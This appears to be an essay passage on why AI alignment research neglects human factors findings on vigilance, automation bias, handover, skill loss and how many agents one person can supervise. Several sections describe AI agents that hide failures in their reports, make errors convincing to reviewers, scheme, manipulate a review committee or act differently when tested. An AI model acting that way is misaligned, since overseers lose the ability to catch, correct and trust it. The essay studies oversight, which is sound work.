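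It takes less effort to send most of the alarms to a machine, as Anthropic's automatic check does when it makes the agent look for a safer route. A false alarm then uses some computing time and may lead to a worse solution, but it doesn't make a person more likely to ignore the next one.

### Taking over from a machine

An alarm does little good if the person who answers it doesn't understand what is happening. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who did a navigation task with help from an expert system that then failed. People with low situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what was happening, took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had while the system was working.

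Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including falling vigilance and complacency, and concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to consider the alternatives, but someone who watches a computer choose can look at the same map without considering them. If Endsley and Kiris are right, a rest break or a warning to pay attention would not be enough, because a person can be wide awake and still not be following the problem.

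The 2017 review *From Here to Autonomy* describes an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over.

Some AI researchers know this literature well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites Endsley's work and a study that found developers becoming "cognitively distant from the code they must review". It recommends pauses at strategic points and interfaces that help people regain awareness during and after an agent's work. It is a position paper, so these proposals are untested.

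The experiment closest to a study of human takeover uses a second agent in place of the person. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), researchers interrupt a coding agent after its first edit, its first test result, or its first edit following a failure. They then give a second agent the same files and one of four kinds of information about what the first agent did, to learn which kind lets it finish the job correctly and efficiently. Running almost the same experiment with a developer as the successor would show what a person needs to know before taking over.

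Developers may seldom need to take over completely. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, found that developers took over most often when an agent had done more than they asked, and even then in only 13.33% of cases. They probably took over more often in these cases because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to remove. Undoing an agent's work also requires much less understanding than finishing a half-built program.

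Coding agents also have an advantage over the machines that human factors researchers usually studied, because they can normally stop and wait. If a developer needs 20 minutes to understand the problem, the project is delayed by 20 minutes, whereas a car on a public road can't wait that long. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), a report on a 2024 workshop, Missy Cummings gives the example of people overseeing autonomous vehicles who could not intervene in time to prevent a crash. The slow decisions that Endsley and Kiris measured will matter most for agents that trade shares, defend networks or control equipment.

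### More automation and harder recovery

A designer might try to avoid these problems by automating less, but this involves a trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall": a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload when the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

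The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. The degree of automation is higher when a system does more of a given function or also takes on later ones, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, from −1 for a perfect reversal to +1 for a perfect match. With more automation, performance tended to improve in routine work (an average of +0.51) and to worsen when people had to resume the work by hand after a breakdown (−0.34), though only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

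The trade-off was strongest where automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. That comparison used only six experiments, but other evidence is consistent with it. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but left the decision to fire to them than when the system was fully automated.

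It is uncertain whether the trade-off holds for experts. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of the four tested air traffic controllers and found no effect on any measure. In their own study of licensed nuclear operators, more automation was associated with better situation awareness. They also report that several airlines wrote policies with fixed levels of automation, then dropped them because pilots combine automatic features in ways that don't fit on a single scale.

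Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not tested their claim. The automation, a computerised system that guided operators through procedures, never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and a good guide should help operators deal with such a fault. They also doubted whether eight crews in each condition were enough to detect an effect, and noted that the operators' own ratings fitted the trade-off. They accept that the question is still open for complex work. The trade-off is therefore fairly well supported for students doing laboratory tasks, but there is little evidence either way for professionals. A senior engineer supervising a coding agent is probably closer to the professionals.

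AI researchers have adopted levels of automation more readily than the evidence about their drawbacks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly criticizes schemes that classify the user's role by how much autonomy an agent has. It argues that they omit the mental demands of each role, such as keeping track of a multi-step plan while judging each request.

However, Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments produced a similar pattern, although they were not designed to test the trade-off. Showing raters selected evidence only supported their analysis and did no harm when the AI was wrong, but showing them the AI's verdict amounted to choosing the answer for them and could mislead them.

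If this pattern holds for agents, a permission prompt involves the developer too late, because the agent has already chosen the command and the developer only has to agree. For a risky step, the agent could instead show two or three options with the evidence for each and have the developer choose. That would be too slow for every command, but it might suit the few that could delete a database. An experiment could compare the two designs using planted errors.

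### Losing skills and never learning them

Recovery also depends on whether the person can still do the work, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for a loss of skill among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

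Learners face a different risk. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill that someone checking an AI's code probably needs most. But a quiz soon after a short task can't show whether people would catch up over months of use.

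Shen and Tamkin did their research at Anthropic, so an AI company with a large alignment programme has tested the problem. The remedies are less developed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that organisations rotate people through oversight duties and create ways to preserve their expertise, which is close to Bainbridge's advice on practising manual control.

Practice can also be less effective when mistakes are recorded. At the National Academies' workshop, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described an AI-based surgical training system that recorded students' mistakes. The students were so afraid of making one that they performed unnaturally, and the training suffered. Companies that use practice sessions to maintain their developers' skills would have to decide who sees the results.

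It is also unclear which skills are worth preserving. A plant operator needed to be able to control the plant by hand because nothing else could do it once the automation failed. A developer whose agent writes a bad function can ask another agent for a new one, so losing fluency in writing code may not matter much, but losing the ability to recognise a bad function would. Developers may be able to keep the second skill without the first, but people have usually learned to recognise bad code by writing code themselves.

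### How many agents one person can supervise

The usual estimate of fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, is the time a machine can work unattended divided by the time it then needs from a person, with one added to the result. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the person can attend to four others while it works, so the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. If the person also needs 5 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, every visit takes 10 minutes and the fan-out falls to 3. A summary that removed the extra 5 minutes would let the person supervise two more agents.

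Five is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that no two agents need help at the same time. In a standard queueing model, both times vary randomly around the same averages. With five agents, an average of one is waiting for attention at any moment, yet the person has nothing to do about a fifth of the time.

The formula also treats attention time as fixed, which suits a robot that only needs a new instruction. An agent that works for longer usually produces more to check. If it works for an hour and its output takes 15 minutes to review, the fan-out is still 5. If the review were assumed to take 5 minutes regardless of the task's length, the formula would give 13. Longer tasks therefore don't let one person supervise more agents unless reviewing also gets faster.

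*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a closely related problem, in which several agents compete for one person who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent can look for an answer itself or ask the person. If it asks something it could have found out alone, it may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer.

In the model, giving an agent more work that it can do without an answer can increase the demands on the person. The agent loses little by waiting when it has something else to do, so it may ask sooner. This goes against the reasoning behind fan-out, which holds that the extra work should leave the person freer because it lengthens the time the agent can run unattended. Designers could respond by making agents take the other agents' needs into account before they ask.

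*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the same limit "oversight saturation". It warns that the activity to review grows with the number of agents, and that reviewers can become saturated long before anything visibly fails. To use fan-out in a design, a company would need to measure how long its own staff take to regain context, since in the example above this makes the difference between five agents and three.

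### If the system misleads its supervisor

In most of the older experiments, the machine's errors were not tailored to what the supervisor would overlook, and the supervisor could recognise an error by looking in the right place. Either condition can fail with modern AI. Wen and colleagues found that training can favour convincing errors, and some work is too difficult for the supervisor to judge.

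When harmful actions are rare, most alarms are false whatever causes the harm, but a misleading agent makes this worse. If it makes harmful actions look so ordinary that the monitor misses 50% of them instead of 5%, only one alarm in 101 is real. The best remedy in Manzey and colleagues' experiments was to let people check an alarm against other information. This won't help if that information is the agent's own explanation, or if the person can't tell a safe command from a dangerous one. Developers could reduce the first problem by showing a record of file changes that comes from the computer rather than the agent.

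Handover also gets harder, because a person needs to know that something has failed before they can take over, and an agent that keeps producing plausible work gives no sign of failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites cases of agents whose reports conceal failures. A summary that helps someone regain context quickly could then mislead them just as quickly. Saving those 5 minutes would allow for two more agents, but at a serious risk of missing failures. A company could test this by planting false statements in some handover notes and counting how many people notice.

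The trade-off between routine performance and recovery probably still applies to tasks that people once did themselves, to whatever extent it applies to experts at all. The finding about recovery does not apply to tasks that nobody could ever do by hand, because there is no manual performance to return to. For those tasks, the only realistic response would be to stop or undo the work.

Leaving the choice of action to the person may also protect them less than the older experiments suggest. Those experiments treated gathering information as the safer function to automate, and the quotations that Jain's fact-checker selected were harmless. But an agent can mislead someone with genuine quotations by leaving out the ones that contradict them. Parrish's judges benefited from quotations, but they saw evidence for both answers, chosen by writers on opposite sides. When one agent gathers all the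 evidence, no opponent supplies what it leaves out.

Skill loss matters more when a system can mislead, because a knowledgeable person is harder to fool. Doctors or programmers who keep practising may notice that something is wrong even when its explanation sounds right. They lose this advantage when the work is beyond any expert's ability to judge. In that case, learning to test results or compare answers from separate systems would probably help more than practising the original task.

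Fan-out changes the most when applied to AI agents, because its formula counts unattended time as a benefit, assuming that a neglected machine at worst sits idle. An agent can do damage in that time, and a misleading one can hide it. Suppose that five agents each take ten actions a minute. In 20 unattended minutes they take 1,000 actions, and if one action in 1,000 is harmful, the supervisor will have one harmful action to find, on average.

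## Explanations for the gap

Six factors might explain why alignment researchers depend on people to catch an AI's mistakes but rarely cite experiments on how well people do this. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations directly, for example by asking alignment researchers what they read and why. The evidence is circumstantial. It comes from what researchers have written, whom they work with, what their experiments cost and how their interests changed once people began using AI agents at work.

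### Systems beyond human judgement

Alignment researchers may have ignored human factors because they were preparing for AI far more capable than its overseers. A pilot who checks the instruments can usually tell that an autopilot has gone wrong, but even an alert overseer may not be able to tell when such an AI has. If this explanation is right, researchers will neglect work on human attention when they write about superhuman systems, but use it when they write about AI that people can still check.

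Bowkis and colleagues explain why human approval might be worth little. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to align their successors. Each generation helps produce a safety assessment of the next, which estimates the probability that the new model is "scheming", or pursuing a hidden goal. Even if no agent sabotages the research, the assessment could be badly wrong, because some of the work has no clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors when judging it. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable one.

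Training agents on human approval can make human review less effective. Suppose that 80% of an agent's research is correct, and that reviewers approve 90% of the correct work and 30% of the incorrect work. Approved work is then correct 92% of the time. If training leaves only the kinds of mistake that reviewers overlook, they might approve 90% of the incorrect work too. Approved work would then be correct 80% of the time, the same as unreviewed work. The approval rate would rise from 78% to 90%, which would look like an improvement.

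Bowkis and colleagues expect some of an agent's mistakes to be unlike human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being watched. A human researcher is unlikely to do this. The mistakes may also be connected. If each of ten independent papers had a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, all ten would do so about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%. In physics, later experiments exposed shared errors such as the belief that light travels through an invisible "aether". Alignment researchers might not get the chance to correct a shared error if it leads a company to release a dangerous system.

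Bowkis and colleagues discuss selecting and training reviewers, designing interfaces that make review easier, and structured deliberation. These methods are much of what human factors has to offer, but the paper considers them "likely to be insufficient, as human judgement is fundamentally limited". It gives no experimental evidence for this. It also keeps people in the process, since scalable oversight can break a hard question into easier ones, but someone still has to judge some of the parts. The future research it suggests includes experiments close to human factors research, on how to organise teams of people and agents and on aids that help non-experts judge difficult work.

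*AI alignment is a human problem* and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) both treat the limits of human judgement as a reason to study it. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the first, as well as the Bowkis paper. The second is a paper whose authors include researchers at UK AISI and at Sampura Research, a new non-profit. It says that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement" and that the human at the end of the chain is fast becoming the weak link.

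The history only partly fits this explanation. The founders of the early institutes expected machines far more capable than people, and they had little use for research on control rooms. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used a cleaning robot as its main example, and the raters in 2017 compared video clips that almost anyone could judge. Expectations of superhuman AI can't easily explain why the researchers on these later projects overlooked work on vigilance and fatigue.

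### AI judges in place of people

Researchers who expect AI to take over judging have little reason to learn how people judge. If this explains the gap, they would tend to use models as judges in their experiments, while researchers who study human judges would expect people to remain useful for a long time.

There is some evidence for both. Many of the later debate experiments used a language model as the judge, and Anthropic let an automatic check that had outperformed the company's paid testers approve commands. Rishub Jain, who led the fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, has since left to co-found Sampura, a non-profit that the Arizona Daily Star describes as "a kind of retort" to companies that use AI to oversee AI. Sampura plans to build a "judge" that combines people and AI.

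Jain's former team debated the issue on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. In a post about their work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote that HCI, cognitive science, psychology, philosophy and education had already explored how to combine human and AI judgement, but they did not list human factors. They also argued that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. In the comments, Charlie Steiner asked for more translation between the jargon of AI and HCI, then disagreed with them about values.

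Steiner argued that people's answers don't directly reveal what they want. The same person gives different answers in different contexts, and may reject their own answer when asked to reflect on it. He also expected AI to become good enough to predict how people would behave in situations they had never faced.

Sophie Bridgers, replying for her co-authors, agreed that people can be wrong about their own values, especially when they are short of time or have poor incentives. But she wrote that an AI's action does not fit human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. People therefore remain the source of information about those values, even when that information is hard to get. She conceded that "accuracy" had been a misleading word for this.

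Bridgers wanted to improve the way developers ask. To write a constitution for an AI to follow, a carefully chosen and trained group could deliberate over a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply in different situations. The group could criticise the draft, and the AI could point out criticisms that contradicted what they had said before.

Steiner thought that trying to make people more accurate was "doomed" as a main plan, because people are inconsistent even in neutral settings and their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone frames an argument. He doubted that a single measure of accuracy could account for this, and added that some people might consider their snap judgements an important part of being human. He preferred to have AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement.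 He argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a capable AI could predict its verdict and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. He also thought a real committee would be easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the AI had learned the right notion of values, or that its predictions were accurate. People would have to check, although they might be able to check less once the AI had proved reliable. She expected some checking to continue, because values change and because an AI that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently in use.

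If an AI correctly predicted the verdicts of 300 real committees, its developers could be about 95% confident that it would be wrong on fewer than 1% of similar proposals. They would learn much less about unfamiliar proposals, which may matter most. The verdicts would also depend on how tired the members were and how the case was presented, so the developers would need to know how such conditions affect people. Steiner could answer that a capable AI would learn those effects itself, but someone would still have to check that it had.

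These comments show that an alignment researcher can take human inconsistency seriously and still see little point in trying to reduce it. They come from only two people, so they can't show how common either view is.

### A community that trains and funds itself

Alignment researchers may never have come across human factors research. If so, they would probably also miss relevant work in other fields, and people who join from those fields would probably bring their own literature.

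The alignment research community is closed, according to Transformer, an online publication about AI. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and a small circle of donors pays for much of this training. Many researchers publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Joining the Alignment Forum requires the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected reasons from researchers outside universities for avoiding the usual machine learning conferences and journals. Some said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. Others said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

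This has caused problems even with closely related fields. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods. Other researchers have warned that studies of scheming in AI may repeat the failures of attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago, partly because members of a tight-knit community can read too much into what they expect to see. Researchers who miss work in language processing would be unlikely to keep up with human factors, a more distant field.

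Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of the field and has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses the funding, which seems more likely to have softened its criticism than exaggerated it. However, its report relies largely on interviews and does not discuss human factors.

The community's defenders say that insularity saves time, because working with someone familiar is easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Saving time is a good reason to publish on a forum instead of waiting for a journal, but it hardly justifies skipping Bainbridge's paper, which takes less than an hour to read.

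Insularity can't be the whole explanation, because AI engineers were disregarding human factors specialists in the 1980s, before the alignment community existed. Alignment researchers have also cited econometrics and decades-old psychology when they thought them useful. And human factors researchers did try to reach AI researchers. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) argued in *AI Magazine* that developers should build AI with "teaming intelligence", the competence to work well as part of a team. Matthew Johnson had helped write the 2011 criticism of how researchers used levels of automation.

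The careers of individual researchers fit this explanation better. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about helping raters, Bridgers (2024) introduced herself as a member of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team with a background in cognitive science. She had studied how people exploit loopholes, as when a child told to clear the floor piles the toys on the bed. She later co-wrote the fact-checking paper that cites Lee and See. She seems to have brought the literature with her, although DeepMind may have hired her because it was already interested in the subject.

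Funders can also support new topics without funding anyone outside the alignment community. Coefficient Giving, which did much to build the alignment field, is now funding research on human judgement through a grant to Sampura. But Sampura's founders were already alignment researchers, and it is not a human factors laboratory.

### The cost of experiments on people

Experiments on people take time to organise, and AI can't do the participants' part. A researcher can run a language model thousands of times overnight, but an experiment with a thousand people requires recruiting, instructing and paying them. If time and money are the obstacle, we would expect alignment researchers to run few experiments on people, keep them short and use models as substitutes where they can. We would still expect them to read older experiments, since reading takes much less time and money than running new ones.

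The costs are considerable for a small project. In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Rishub Jain budgeted $20,000 for one round of research in 2026 on how people and AI can identify harm together. Of this, $16,000 was for experiments on people, $3,500 for running models and $500 for hosting a website. He also planned to build a new platform for collecting ratings, because the platforms academics use have many problems.

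But cost is not always an obstacle. Christiano and colleagues spent very little on raters in 2017, and Anthropic could afford more than a thousand testers.

Rare events cost more to study. To see how people handle 200 harmful actions when only one action in 1,000 is harmful, researchers would need participants to review 200,000 actions. At ten seconds each, this would take about 556 hours and cost roughly $11,000 at $20 an hour. That would use most of Jain's budget for experiments, but it is a small sum for a large AI company. Cost is therefore a better explanation for why students and non-profits have not run such an experiment than for why large AI companies have not.

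*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, criticises existing oversight research for consisting mostly of frameworks and arguments or controlled studies of narrow, usually artificial checking tasks. Researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real work. Cost would explain this pattern, because short checking tasks are cheap to study and frameworks are even cheaper to produce. Human factors researchers faced the same cost problem, but they had government sponsors.

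The time it takes to study human participants may matter as much as money. By the time researchers have recruited participants and analysed the results, the model they tested may be out of date. However, human attention changes much more slowly than AI does, so findings about it can outlast the technology used in the study. Mackworth's finding is still useful almost 80 years later, even though the clock he used is obsolete.

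Cost is also hard to distinguish from the belief that AI will replace human judges, because either could lead researchers to run the same experiment with language models in place of people. Sampura's founders think most researchers on scalable oversight make this substitution partly because it is faster and cheaper, and partly because many expect people to matter less as AI improves.

### Weaknesses within human factors

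Supervisory control research may have little to offer alignment researchers. Many human factors studies cover a single industry, and their results may not hold in others. The field has also struggled to predict how people will perform with a new system. If this explains why alignment researchers rarely use the research, other engineers should have found it unhelpful too.

In their dispute with David Kaber over levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning report that designers hoped to use scales of automation levels to decide how much to automate and to predict how that would affect people. The hope goes back to 1951, when Paul Fitts and colleagues compared what people and machines each do better. In 1985, Price objected that this would take large quantities of data on human performance that did not exist and "probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning believe Price was right. They consider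 complex workplaces different in kind from simple ones, and therefore think more laboratory data would not be enough.

Among the four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that did not rely on students, performance on routine work improved with more automation in one, got worse in another and showed no relation in the other two. Practitioners also have doubts. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect said that his technical group had spent five or six meetings reviewing two of the scales. When he asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, nobody said yes.

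Kaber accepts that the predictions have been imprecise, but he thinks more detailed models could improve them. He argues that the scales are handy, that designers have nothing better, and that the car industry has adopted one for automated driving. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep a model that predicts badly. They add that the driving scale is a simplification that interested parties agreed on, and that it leaves out systems such as automatic emergency braking. They would prefer to work upwards from prototypes and realistic simulations.

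This dispute is only about levels of automation, and the experiments on vigilance and automation bias don't depend on them. It also creates a problem for the explanation, because if alignment researchers had chosen what to borrow by its quality, they should have been most reluctant to borrow levels of automation. Yet this is one of the few human factors ideas that was clearly borrowed, in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*. A scale that fits into a short table may be easier to pass on than a finding about how people behave.

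There is also little sign that alignment researchers considered human factors research and rejected it. A researcher who had rejected it would probably cite it at least once to explain why, although researchers don't always mention work they read but didn't use.

### The route through law and policy

Human factors findings may have reached lawyers and policy researchers instead of alignment researchers. If so, terms such as "automation bias" should be more prominent in laws and policy papers than in alignment papers.

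Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, online edition) requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much, which the law calls automation bias.

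These rules do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses, such as education and asylum decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published in its official journal on 24 July 2026 (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

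*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) found that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the legislative history barely explains why. An opinion from the European Parliament had mentioned experiments on the subject, but the final text does not. The paper also argues that the Act makes the wrong party responsible for awareness of the bias, or at least too few parties. The Act gives this responsibility to the provider, but the organisation that uses the system controls workload, training and accountability, which also affect automation bias.

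A provider might try to meet the requirement with a warning notice. This probably would not work, because Skitka's students and Jain's raters received warnings and still followed wrong advice. The law currently uses the name of a human factors finding but includes little of what researchers have learned about it. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research and to hold both parties responsible.

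*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University policy brief, made fuller use of the research. It traced automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, with a case study of each. For organisations, it compared the US Army's Patriot missile defence system with a similar system. The Army usually ran Patriot in automatic mode and trained its operators with rote drills. In 2003, Patriot units twice mistook coalition aircraft for threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly fire incidents, an operator confirmed the system's mistake.

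The US Navy gave crews using its Aegis weapons system a larger role in decisions and taught them that parts of the system could fail. Yet in 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although Aegis had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft. In a brief on weapons, cars and aircraft, Kahn and her co-authors concluded that a human in the loop can't prevent every error. The brief is relevant to alignment because the operators of the Patriot missile system it describes were in much the same position as a developer who approves an AI agent's dangerous command.

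*The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Berkman Klein Center, 2021) quotes Ben Green, who argues that policymakers and companies should face the limits of human oversight and stop presenting human involvement as a cure for the harms of algorithms. A law that requires an overseer can make a system look safer without making it safer.

The use of these findings in law and policy does little to explain why they did not reach alignment, since lawyers and engineers can use the same finding. Work with regulators could have left human factors researchers too busy to approach AI companies, but there is no evidence that it did. Alignment researchers may also have come to regard human control as a matter for policy. The 2016 research agenda by Russell and his co-authors places it among short-term questions about cars and weapons, but one document is weak support.

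### What changed when people began using agents

Since 2024, more researchers have written about the limits of human oversight, as in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and *Keeping an Eye on AI*. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu et al., 2026) analyses where and why different ways of combining people and AI succeed or fail. This recent work offers a rough test of the six explanations, because they imply different things about what should happen once agents come into everyday use.

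| Explanation | Expected change in interest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is about superhuman AI | Rises for present-day agents but not for superhuman AI | Mostly as expected |
| AI will replace human judges | Falls as AI judges improve | AI judges spread, but interest in people rose |
| The community is closed | Rises if people with other training or new funders join | Mostly as expected |
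| Experiments on people cost too much | Rises for studies of existing records, less for experiments | Mostly as expected |
| Human factors has little to offer | Stays low | Rose, though often as citations and proposals |
| Findings went to law and policy | Follows legal deadlines | Rose while the EU was postponing its rules |

The evidence fits the explanation that alignment research neglects human factors because it focuses on superhuman AI. Today's agents misread instructions and delete the wrong files, mistakes an attentive person can often catch. Researchers who study these agents face a problem that human factors specialists would recognise. Many of them cite human factors work, whereas Bowkis and colleagues, writing about superintelligence in the same year, cite almost none.

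AI agents have also given alignment researchers their own reason to care about tired overseers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, a developer who approves a risky command without reading it helps teach the next agent that such commands are acceptable.

The cost explanation still holds. Agents leave detailed logs, so Anthropic could study its users' sessions, and He and colleagues could study a company's pull requests, without recruiting anyone, but long experiments with rare, planted failures are still scarce. The insularity explanation also still holds, because much of the new work comes from people trained in other fields, such as the Dagstuhl group and the cognitive scientists at UK AISI.

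The expectation that AI will replace human judges is a weaker explanation, at least in its simplest form. Its supporters could say that as AI takes over routine checks, the few decisions left to people become harder and more important, and so worth studying. That may well be true, but the argument is easier to make in hindsight than it would have been in advance.

The test is weak for two reasons. First, nobody has measured whether the share of alignment papers that deal with human attention has risen, and the papers discussed here were chosen for their subject. Second, several causes changed at about the same time. Agents came into wide use within a few years of governments becoming large funders of AI safety, so it is hard to say whether the new problem or the new funding brought in the cognitive scientists.

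Some of the explanations would also produce the same citation patterns. A researcher who has never heard of Bainbridge won't cite her, and neither will one who read her paper and found it useless, so reference lists don't show whether the cause is insularity or weaknesses in human factors. They also don't separate insularity from the focus on superhuman AI, because people who joined the early alignment community acquired its training and its expectations together.

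Jain plans to let other projects use his rating platform for free, which may soon make it easier to tell whether alignment researchers avoid human judges because of cost or because they believe AI will replace them. Projects would still have to pay their participants, but they would not have to build a platform. If many researchers then replace their model judges with people, cost and inconvenience were probably holding them back. If few do, it would be more likely that they expect human judges to become unnecessary.
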